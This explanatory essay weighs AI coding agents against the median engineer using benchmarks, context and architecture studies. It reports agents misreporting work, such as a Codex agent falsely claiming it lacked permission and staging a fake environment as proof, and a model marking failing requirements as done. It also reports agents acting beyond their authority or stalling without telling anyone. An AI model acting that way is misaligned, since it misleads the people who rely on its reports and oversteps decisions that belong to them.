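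Cognition says its experience with Devin, the coding agent it sells, suggests that software engineering by agents is "far from solved". Outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria in its FrontierCode benchmark are reasonable, because Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent check. The models also ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, which could explain some of the differences in their results.

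### When the agent reports success and is wrong

A reviewer also has to decide how far to trust an agent's account of its own work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a bad case from mid-2025. Luu wanted to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. The code had no tests, so Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search the changes made between two dates.

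Codex first named a change made after the second date, which couldn't have been the cause. After another wrong answer or two, it named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal development environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video from a separate test browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Still suspicious, Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had set up an artificial environment that made it look as if the change had caused the bug.

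False reports like this waste time because the engineer has to check everything. Suppose a fix takes an engineer an hour, an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and a full check takes 15 minutes. If the agent always reported its failures, the engineer could skim the successful fixes for five minutes each and do the others by hand, for an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes per task. If the agent reports success every time, each fix needs a full check, and the average rises to 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes. The agent fixes bugs equally well in both cases but saves the engineer less time in the second. Convincing false evidence is worse still, because it takes longer to detect and the engineer may miss it entirely.

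The incident involved an early GPT-5 model and is only one person's experience, but Luu still saw confident mistakes in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, produced an analysis in which one task used 514% of the available resources. Benchmarks may not help people choose a more trustworthy model either. Opus 4.8 came first in a benchmark that tests whether models detect false information, while the GPT models did badly. But Luu and the few people Luu asked had found that Opus made up bad explanations more often than GPT-5.5 in real programming work.

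Luu nevertheless called the episode with Codex a great experience, apparently sincerely, because it led to using agents much more. Luu later built a system that turns customers' support messages into pull requests. People review every fix, and so far they know of no false alarms. Luu also found that almost any sensible precaution reduced false bug reports, such as having several agents check a bug independently or having them produce a video and then examine it. This is good evidence that agents can help with routine bugs when they have a suitable harness. It is weaker evidence that they match the median engineer, since someone with Luu's experience designed the checks and people still read the results.

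The tests that agents write are another weak point. According to Luu, people who care about testing rate agents' default tests between worthless and marginally useful. Luu quotes the compiler engineer Em Chu, who finds them only "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Most people who praise these tests did very little testing before. Many ordinary engineers may be in that group, so agents could be worse at testing than a specialist and still match the median engineer.

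Luu also gives a reason not to treat review as the final standard. The chip company Centaur, where Luu used to work, didn't review code by default. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that constantly generated and ran new tests, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. A firm that tested this heavily could perhaps accept agents' code without reading it. But Luu found that agents need a lot of direction to write good tests of this kind, so a person would still have to supply much of the skill.

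### Whether people would do any better

The median engineer's first submission often comes back with comments too. OpenAI points out that open-source pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The human changes in METR's study had been through this process, while the AI changes were first drafts. Even so, the maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes.

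METR's figures imply that the five models produced an acceptable change on their first attempt in about 23% of all tasks, a total that includes those where their code failed the tests. To beat that, the median engineer would have needed to write an acceptable first draft, in an unfamiliar project, on about one task in four. Nobody measured whether the median engineer could, though the bar seems low. The engineers who wrote the original changes aren't a good substitute, because contributors to scikit-learn or pytest are unlikely to be typical of the profession.

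FrontierCode scores are even harder to compare with the median engineer's. The developers who write its tasks also decide which criteria are blocking, and Cognition describes them as world-class. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. One reason is that Cognition's checks often found rare cases that the merged version handled badly. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some changes that good engineers wrote and good reviewers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark. A score of 45.5% could be well above or well below what the median engineer would get.

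Other differences favour the agents. METR did not require them to write proper tests, which human contributors normally have to write. Open-source projects also keep their code and much of their discussion in public, whereas a reviewer at a private firm may reject a change because of something the agent could not look up. Engineers usually remember a comment they have received twice, so their first drafts should improve over the months that the job reading covers.

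Letting agents respond to feedback would probably close some of the gap. An agent can revise a change within minutes, and problems such as a badly chosen name or a duplicated function are easy to fix once someone points them out. But the reviewer has to find them first, so an agent that gets every change accepted after five rounds of review may cost a firm more than an engineer who needs two.

A fair blind comparison of agents and engineers on ordinary tickets would have to give both sides the same project guidelines and automated checks, and let them revise their work after review. Researchers would record how many changes reviewers eventually accepted, how much reviewer time each change took, and how many caused problems in the following months. They could test both the task reading and the ticket reading by using separate groups of tickets for engineers who know the codebase and for newcomers.

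Such a study would be expensive. It would need nearly 400 changes each from agents and people to have a good chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%. That is about eight times as many human changes as METR used. METR suggested a simpler version that would compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished change. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either study.

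## Context: what an agent must know about a codebase and its organisation

The boiler firm's agent missed the nightly billing export when it added the "preferred call time" field, and a colleague had to point it out. The agent lacked context, which could mean several things. The codebase might have been too big for it to take in. It might have been able to open the export code easily but never looked for it, or read it early in the session and lost track of it. Or it might have read every file and still not known that the billing company's software rejects unfamiliar columns, because nobody had written that down.

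A bigger context window helps only if the text the agent needs doesn't fit in the current one. Better search and memory help if the agent overlooks or forgets something it could have read. If nobody wrote the fact down, the agent has to ask a person or learn it from a mistake.

### Fitting the text in

A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Some leading models now have windows of a million tokens, which can hold 100,000 lines of code at about ten tokens per line. That is a fifth the size of the largest codebases Lifland and Jurkovic considered when they listed what AI still lacked. Each file the agent opens and each page of test output during a session takes up some of that space.

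Coding models produce text more slowly with large context windows. *You don't need long context* (2026) measured how fast three of them could produce text on the same chips, and found that cutting the window from 256,000 tokens to 16,000 made them between 3.6 and 7 times as fast. The paper's alternative is to store long inputs as files and let the agent read pieces of them with ordinary command-line tools. This suits codebases, which are already stored as files, but the agent then has to carry out many steps in a row instead of reading one long text.

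A model can't necessarily use everything that fits in its context window, either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model still reaches a chosen level of reliability on a given kind of task. A model might find a single fact among 128,000 tokens but make mistakes with much shorter inputs when a change depends on how several files fit together. In one study cited there, most leading models stopped getting more accurate beyond about 64,000 tokens. On LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark, nine models got substantially worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, or roughly 3,200 lines, although their advertised windows ran from 128,000 tokens to a million. Those models are old, so the limits are probably higher today.

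Codebase size is the weakest part of the argument against the forecast. The median engineer can't keep 100,000 lines in mind either and works by reading selectively. Whether an agent reads the right parts matters more than how large the codebase is.

### How an agent finds what it needs

Suppose the boiler firm asks an agent to move it to a new billing company. The harness first loads the instruction file, a document in the codebase with standing advice, such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. The agent then searches the code for words like "invoice", opens the files that match and follows references from one file to the next. Some harnesses also offer retrieval, in which a separate program ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the request and gives the model the top few.

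To find every program that uses the customer table, the agent might have to read 50 files, so it may hand the question to a sub-agent. The sub-agent is another copy of the model with an empty context window, which reads the files and sends back a paragraph. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues) splits code editing itself between two specialised sub-agents, because irrelevant text otherwise builds up in the main agent's window and makes its work worse.

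The agent can also save notes to a file as it works. When the window starts to fill, the harness compacts the session. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model summarises the work so far and the session continues with only that summary and the last few exchanges. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually do this well before the window is full, because models get less reliable as it fills. Anthropic recommends compacting at around 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. An agent with a million-token window may therefore use only a small part of it at a time.

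All of these methods can miss the billing export. The export job sends all the columns of the customer table without naming them, so a search for "phone" or "call time" won't find it. Retrieval by meaning may not find it either, since code that sends data to a billing company has little to do with phoning customers. A sub-agent may leave out something the main agent's question didn't cover. An instruction file would help if it mentioned the export, but somebody has to write the rule and keep it up to date. Rules can also be too broad, as Cherny's blue button showed.

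Notes can also go out of date, because the code may change after the agent writes them. *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark in which users edit the code while the agent is working on it, concludes that current models are largely unable to notice such changes, resolve conflicts and recheck the affected behaviour.

Running several agents at once creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents sent each other vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages, broke their commitments, and had wrong ideas about what the others were doing. Agents released since then may coordinate better.

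### What gets lost in a long session

Compaction lowers test scores less than one might expect. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with three leading models on three benchmarks with long tasks, including ProgramBench. For the two models with million-token windows, the harness could compact early or late with no measurable difference in scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, did worse with early compaction on one benchmark and, less clearly, on another. No method did better than the default, in which the model summarises its own work, and methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points.

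But the summaries left out things that the scores didn't measure. ProgramBench gives agents a set of rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about a third of them on average. Later summaries dropped more. An agent that forgets such a rule can still pass every test, so nothing reminds it. Similarly, an agent told to keep new columns out of the billing export might comply for the first hour of a session, then add one in the third hour because a summary dropped the instruction.

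One remedy, used in *AutoCompact* (2026), is to keep the original instructions word for word and summarise only the work that follows. *AutoCompact* also trains the agent to choose when to compact, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the repair. The trained agent passed fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its requests to compact. A constraint that someone mentions halfway through the session can still be lost if the summary omits it.

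Long sessions also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the context window. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents making chains of dependent decisions in ordinary sessions and in sessions whose context had been compressed or padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in ordinary sessions and about 0.50 in sessions with compressed context. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a two-step task.

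| Steps | Ordinary context | Compressed context |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 82% |
| 8 | 79% | 69% |
| 16 | 71% | 53% |
| 32 | 61% | 36% |

Padding lowered success overall but didn't make the decline steeper, so the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. The result for compressed context looks inconsistent with the compaction study, where summaries did little harm. The effect of compression probably depends on what is discarded. A good summary keeps most of what the agent needs, and a coding agent can recover some of the rest by reopening files or rerunning tests.

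*Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tests agents on long coding sessions. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of five to 15 requests that would take a person several hours apiece, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks went unsolved by any model. If a chain has ten steps and every one has to succeed, a success rate of about 84% per step would produce a total that low, so the agents may still be quite good at each request on its own.

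### SWE-CoWork's two numbers

Firms spread information across people as well as files, and several new benchmarks test agents in simulated organisations. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 development assignments, each in a different real codebase and with 26 simulated colleagues who have different responsibilities and know different things. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The agent starts with a handover text of about 200 words and has access to a project board, documents, old chats and earlier proposed changes. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that the agent has to ask about. The agent has eight hours to find out what to build, write it, test it and leave a handover note.

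Two of the eleven models were far ahead of the rest.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving (best of the others) | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Both columns can be right because an assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass. Suppose an assignment has eight requirements and the agent has a 63% chance of meeting each. It will meet about five on average, but if the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting all eight is 0.63^8, or about 2.5%. The actual completion rate is higher, probably because an agent that gets one part of an assignment right is more likely to get the others right.

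Stripe, the payments company, found a similar gap when it tested agents on connecting software to its service. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of the runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

Lei and colleagues tested whether the SWE-CoWork agents failed because they didn't know enough about the organisation. They gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. The same improvement would raise the completion rate from 2.5% to 15% in the example with eight requirements. In the experiment, the extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else was still wrong.

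The records of Claude Opus 5.5's runs show that, on average, 93% of its first questions about an item went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and in 153 of those it never followed up. It often failed to implement properly even the requirements it knew, and 255 of the 826 it reported as done failed their tests. In 49 runs it stopped with work still open.

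An employee who made these mistakes would soon be corrected, and avoiding them doesn't take years of experience. Following up on an unanswered question mostly requires keeping a list, so better training or a better harness might fix that failure fairly soon.

The low completion rate is still weak evidence about the median engineer, because no people attempted the assignments and a language model simulated all the colleagues. The assignments are also far from routine work, since the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average. Few engineers could write that much in an unfamiliar codebase in eight hours, let alone pass every hidden test.

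### A billing task from a private company

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to ordinary business software. The company licensed private codebases from firms, so models can't have seen the code or the solutions on the public internet. Of the eight models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst, at 16.2%.

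One task that sounds like plain CRUD work is to add the tax rate, tax amount and total to a company's invoices, which are going out without tax. The agent has to account for the different ways businesses on the platform handle tax. Some set their own rate, some use a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business has chosen. The agent also has to call the test or live version of the tax service, depending on the account, and flag any address the service rejects without holding up the invoice. Once a customer has paid, it has to report the sale to the tax service under the right invoice number.

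Almost all of this is in the instructions. The hard part is finding where the system stores each business's choice, product category and account type, and handling every combination. Specific Labs says anything its checks require is either in the instructions or reasonably discoverable. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents find and use existing information, and they struggled even with that. In a real firm, an agent would also have to deal with rules nobody had written down.

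Real-SWE has only ten tasks, which limits the conclusions it can support. Specific Labs ran each task eight times per model, so 38.8% means 31 successes in 80 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. But METR's data showed that an agent usually gets the same result each time it tries a task, so the benchmark behaves more like a sample of ten, with a margin of up to 30 points. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four successful attempts.

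### Getting requirements out of people

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where a single user has the missing information. It uses 75 tasks from existing benchmarks, each in two versions. In one, the agent receives the full instructions. In the other, a simulated user starts with a vague request, looks at the agent's work and brings up the remaining requirements one at a time. This user is modelled on the terse, fussy senior developers who appeared most often in records of real sessions.

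Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The conversations with the simulated user took more than three times as many steps and cost two to four times as much.

The user's manner explains only a small part of the drop. When the researchers replaced the fussy user with a neutral one who gave out requirements on request, both models solved 29.3%, still far below their scores with full instructions. The strongest models had little trouble guessing what the user wanted, since their first plans covered over 80% of the goals, although the model that graded the plans may have scored them too high. In about a third of the faults the researchers identified, the agent forgot a requirement from earlier in the conversation. In another third, it understood the requirement but wrote faulty code. In about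 12%, the simulated user never mentioned something the agent needed, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that conversation can help a great deal. It tested newer models on 72 bug-fixing tasks, with a simulated user who might describe the symptom vaguely or blame the wrong cause. No model had fixed more than 31.9% of the bugs after one message, but GPT-6 Astra had fixed 81.9% by the eighth turn.

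The two benchmarks seem to conflict because Raghavendra and colleagues compared conversation with complete written instructions, which are better, while Wu and colleagues compared it with a single incomplete message, which is worse. Most tickets probably fall between the two. The agent also had a lot of help in reaching 81.9%, because the simulated user knew which tests had failed and chose what to say accordingly. In a real firm, somebody would have to try the fix and notice what was still wrong.

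Simulated users are a weak point in all this research. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared several simulators with the real users in recorded sessions, scoring the similarity of their replies from 0 to 100. The approach from SWE-Interact scored 33, and the best one scored only 49. In 70% of its conversations, the SWE-Interact user asked for work that the real user had never requested. SWE-Interact's scores may therefore understate how well agents deal with people.

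### Knowing what to leave to others

An engineer also has to know which decisions belong to somebody else. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested this in 60 occupations by giving an agent one person's job in a simulated organisation for a day. In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director whose schedule had to change. It updated the listings and told the right people, but in two runs out of three it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, showed that it should wait.

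The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled 68.2% of the workdays correctly on a single try. Given three tries per workday, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% but all three times on only 50.0%. Across all models, agents passed 92.8% of checks on technical work and 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with other people. Letting the models reason for longer reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

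Software teams have similar limits on who may approve what. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), four or five agents act for different members of a team. Each has private records, and only some can approve or submit a change. When the agent responsible for a sign-off couldn't read its records, teams using Claude Opus 5.5 waited until they ran out of turns, while teams using two other models usually submitted the change without the sign-off. A sensible employee would tell someone that the records couldn't be read.

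The most recent results are better. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published in December, simulates a nine-hour workday with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. A day counts as solved only if the agent does everything required and nothing forbidden. Of the 56 days tested, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. As with FrontierCode, the answer depends heavily on whether the forecast is about the best model or a typical one.

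### The new hire

A supporter of the forecast can argue that new employees lack context too. CoworkerBench has the best evidence for this, because professionals also did its simulated workdays. Those without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks and got 6.2% of the days entirely right. The average agent beat the whole group of professionals, most of whom had an assistant, by 26 percentage points on technical checks and did about as well as they did on discretion and fairness. The comparison disadvantaged the professionals, because the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time.

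But new hires become familiar with an organisation over time. Barres and colleagues asked participants about 286 of the checks they had missed, and they thought they would have met 204 of them, or 71%, in their own jobs. If the same share applied to every check the unassisted group missed, that group would have met about 83% of the checks in their own jobs, compared with about 79% for the average model and about 90% for the three strongest set-ups. This estimate is rough, because people may overestimate themselves and some of the improvement would come from having more time. Still, it suggests that familiarity with an organisation can improve performance by more than the gap between newcomers and the average agent.

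In the earlier example of three engineers and three systems, a newcomer scored 2 on a system, the AI scored 5 and the engineer who knew the system scored 9. If the newcomer's score rises steadily from 2 to 9 over a year, they pass the AI after about five months. Someone who stays for three years is ahead of the AI for most of that time, and the median engineer is more likely to be settled in a job than new to it. The context objection therefore only slightly weakens the task reading of the forecast, which compares the agent with newcomers, but it weakens the ticket and job readings much more.

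The example assumes that the AI's score stays at 5. A model doesn't change when somebody corrects it during a session, so the correction lasts only if the agent or a person saves it somewhere. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MemCoder, which learns from a project's history and stores solutions that people have approved. They report a 9.4% improvement on SWE-bench Verified over DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. The gain is encouraging but modest, and the benchmark is old and uses public code. Agents do have an advantage over new employees, because every copy of an agent can use a lesson once it is in a shared file, while each new employee has to learn it again.

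Newer models also cope better without experience. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6 Astra handled 50.0% of the workdays on a single try, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released within months, handled 68.2%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed, and GPT-6 Astra was one of the four. SWE-CoWork, CoworkerBench and ORGWorld don't measure learning on the job, since each lasts about one working day. A fair test would leave an agent in the same organisation for months and check whether it stopped repeating its mistakes.

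### The model or its access

Some failures of context happen because a firm limits its agents' access. If the boiler firm's agent can see the code but not the team's chat, it can't look up an old conversation about the billing export or ask the colleague who remembers it. A person with the same restrictions would miss the export too. The job reading assumes the agent has an employee's access, so a failure that better access would fix doesn't count against the model's ability. Such failures still affect whether agents outperform engineers at a particular firm this December.

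Better access doesn't help an agent that fails to use it. Cornelißen notes that in SWE-CoWork, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average and learned about 2% of the requirements they held. The best models ask questions, but they forget to follow up and sometimes act without waiting for an answer. These are weaknesses of the model and the harness, and recent progress suggests they won't last long.

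Some knowledge is harder to get because nobody thinks of it until something goes wrong. The colleague who caught the export problem remembered it when she saw the new column. She might not have mentioned it if the agent had just asked her whether there was anything it should know. To catch the problem without her, an agent would need a record of the last time the export broke, or the habit of checking what else reads a table before changing it. An agent that checked could have found the export job, but not the billing company's rule about unfamiliar columns.

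How much this matters depends on how often routine tickets contain such a trap. Suppose an agent gets 95% of ordinary tickets right and an engineer who knows the system gets 90%, but on tickets with an unstated constraint the agent gets 40% and the engineer 80%. If *q* is the share of tickets with an unstated constraint, the agent does better overall when

0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* > 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*

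which is true when *q* is below one in nine. These success rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *q* in real firms. If it is one ticket in 50, agents could already be ahead on routine work, and if it is one in five, the engineer who knows the system still wins.

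## Architectural decisions and reasoning about hard problems

An agent that knew every fact about a firm's systems could still make bad decisions about how to structure them. These architectural decisions affect many parts of a system, are hard to undo, and show their quality only after months or years. AI can now reason about hard problems, so sceptics of the forecast are out of date when they say that it is bad at this work because it can't. But it could still be bad at architecture for other reasons.

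### Splitting a payments system

Suppose the boiler firm grows until it has 20 software engineers, all working on one program with one database. The program books visits, stores customer records and takes payments. A fault in the booking pages sometimes stops payments too, so one engineer proposes moving payments into a separate service, a program that runs on its own and exchanges messages with the main program over the network.

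The firm has at least three options.

| Option | Advantage in the first months | Possible cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the payments code but keep it in the main program | Cheap and easy to undo | A fault elsewhere can still stop payments |
| Separate service with its own database | Payments continue when the booking pages fail | Some reports and refunds need data from two places |
| Separate service that shares the old database | Quick to build | A change to a shared table can break both programs |

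Some drawbacks of the second option are hard to see at first. In the old program, the database could record a payment and mark the visit as paid in a single step, so either both changes happened or neither did. After the split, the main program sends a request to the payment service and waits for a reply. If the reply gets lost, the main program can't determine whether the customer has paid, and if it resends the request, the customer may pay twice. Engineers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the service ignore repeats, but they have to remember to do it everywhere the firm takes money.

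Other consequences of the split depend on what the firm does next. If the finance team asks a year later for a weekly list of unpaid visits by region, an engineer can no longer get it with one query, because the regions and payments are in separate databases. Somebody has to build and maintain a job that copies data between them. If the firm instead opens an online shop for spare parts, the shop can use the payment service straight away, and the split looks like good planning.

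Suppose that splitting payments into a separate service now takes eight engineer-weeks, plus four a year to run the extra service, or 20 weeks over three years. Splitting at the end of the three years, when much more code depends on payments, takes 40 weeks. If *p* is the probability that the firm will need a separate service by then, waiting takes 40*p* weeks on average, so splitting now is less work when *p* is above one half. An agent might estimate the engineering work well by reading the code. But *p* depends on the firm's plans and its market, and the people who run the firm may not know it either.

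### Why architecture is hard to train and test

AI companies can train a model on ordinary coding tasks by letting it make many attempts and rewarding those that pass the tests. At ten minutes per attempt, a single copy of the model gets more than 50,000 results in a year, while the payments decision produces one. The firm builds only one of the options, so it never finds out how the others would have turned out.

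That one result is also a poor guide to whether the decision was good. If *p* is 70%, splitting now is the right choice, yet three times in ten the firm will never need the separate service and will seem to have wasted 20 weeks. Suppose good architects' decisions turn out well 70% of the time and average architects' decisions 60%. Researchers would need about 350 decisions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and one engineer may make only a few such decisions a year. This also makes it hard to tell which engineers are good at architecture, and some with excellent reputations may just have been lucky.

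Tests help much less with architectural decisions than with ordinary coding. In Redwood Research's experiments, agents could do months of work because the next test run exposed most bad decisions. But a well-designed payment service and a badly designed one can both pass every test on the day they go live. The difference shows when somebody asks for a change that the bad design makes difficult. By then the database holds a year of customers' payments and other programs depend on the service, so engineers have to fix the design without losing money or records.

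### Solving a hard problem that somebody has already defined

In October 2026, AI solved a very hard problem in theoretical computer science. The problem concerned 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle in which the goal is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names up to three variables, gives a value for each, and holds if at least one of them has that value. The obvious method is to try all 2^*n* combinations, so each additional variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the widely used assumption that no method can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

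*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than *n*, as the square root of *n* does. With 100 variables, 2^100 is about 10^30 steps, while 2^√100 is 1,024, though the real algorithm is much slower than this example. The algorithm also counts the combinations that satisfy the conditions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist.

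An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. There is also a version of the result in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result at about the same time.

No person had found such an algorithm, and the median software engineer couldn't have. The unqualified claim that AI can't reason about hard problems is therefore false.

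The result doesn't show that AI is good at architecture, though. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, even in the version that reaches the paper's best bound, OpenAI's algorithm starts to do better than trying every combination only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The theorem matters a great deal to theorists, but an engineer who wanted to plan the boiler firm's visits faster would be wrong to use the algorithm. A current model would probably recognise this, because it is an easy judgement. But success at proving that an algorithm works is only weak evidence of success at deciding whether to put it in a product.

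The statement of the 3-SAT problem contains everything needed to solve it. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and Lean can confirm a correct proof. In the payments example, the code leaves out important facts, the firm can realistically try only one design, and no program can check whether it chose well.

Some architectural work consists of hard reasoning about defined problems. If the boiler firm decides to split off payments, somebody has to make sure no sequence of crashes, lost messages and repeated requests can charge a customer twice. People find this difficult because events can happen in so many orders. But the requirement is exact, and engineers can use software to check a proposed design against it. AI's results in mathematics suggest the best models could already be better at this than most engineers.

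The remaining objection is that architectural work requires judgement. Somebody has to guess which changes the firm will want and decide how much complexity to accept in preparing for them. Good reasoning helps with both, but a model can't get the answers by reasoning alone.

### How agents' designs hold up

Researchers can get feedback sooner by giving an agent a series of new requirements and seeing how well its early decisions hold up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem, then extends its own code at each later one. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. It never sees the tests, and at each new stage it gets the existing code but not the earlier conversation.

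In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure instead of text, and the fifth adds three more languages. Adding languages is much easier for an agent that has kept each language's rules separate, because one that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it.

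None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can count against an agent repeatedly. Without the earlier tests, it passed 28.1% of the stages, and it passed the tests of the main, explicitly described features at 66.8%. It usually got the central features right and missed something else, often an unusual case that the instructions didn't spell out.

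Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up with each branch. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above ten. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 25 and 144 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 25 × √144 = 300, and the ten small ones have a total mass of 10 × 4 × √25 = 200. Erosion is 300/500, or 60%.

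Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Claude wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options instead of one piece of code to handle them all. No single addition would count as an architectural decision, but together they made the program's structure worse.

Human code often gets worse over time too. Orlanski and colleagues sampled the histories of 473 public Python projects and found that erosion had increased in 53% of them. The table compares average verbosity and erosion.

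| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All 15 models, told only to solve the problem | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, also told which bad habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When given instructions about quality, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise. But the instructions also lowered the share of stages where it passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated from stage to stage, though it started out better. The benchmark's basic instructions probably make agents look worse at design than they could be, because they don't tell agents that quality matters.

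It is also hard to say how much of the agents' failure was due to bad design. They passed the main tests in 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end, but the later requirements may have been harder. A better experiment would start half the runs at a late stage with well-designed code written by someone else. If agents did much better in those runs, their own earlier design would be the cause. To compare agents with people, the experiment would also need people to attempt the same problems, since the human projects in the table had different requirements and some were far larger.

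SlopCodeBench also favours flexible designs because the new requirements always arrive, which is like setting *p* to 1 in the payments example. In real firms, many of the changes engineers prepare for never happen, and the extra code makes the system harder to understand. An agent that always built for six programming languages would do well on the code search problem and waste a lot of effort elsewhere.

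*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes to systems that people had designed. Each of its 48 tasks takes one of seven established Python projects from one release to the next, which means changing 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 11 of these 48 (22.9%), and the best model solved 12. As with SWE-CoWork, a model can fail a task despite writing a lot of working code, because each task has 874 tests on average and failing one can be enough. The paper therefore also proposed a measure that gives credit for partial progress.

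*SWE-EVO* is better evidence about coordinating a big change than about architecture, because the projects' maintainers had already chosen the structure. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) concludes only, from an earlier *SWE-EVO* result, that success on separate problems doesn't establish that an agent can plan long-term or keep earlier features working. Orlanski and colleagues mention similar results from another benchmark, EvoClaw, in which agents built on their own code over 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

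All these results are from older models. The newest models in SlopCodeBench are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *SWE-EVO* dates from December 2025. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the scores are probably out of date. The gap between single tasks and long sequences of changes may have persisted, because agents still failed most of the chains of requests in the newer Multi-step SWE benchmark.

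### What a senior engineer does without being asked

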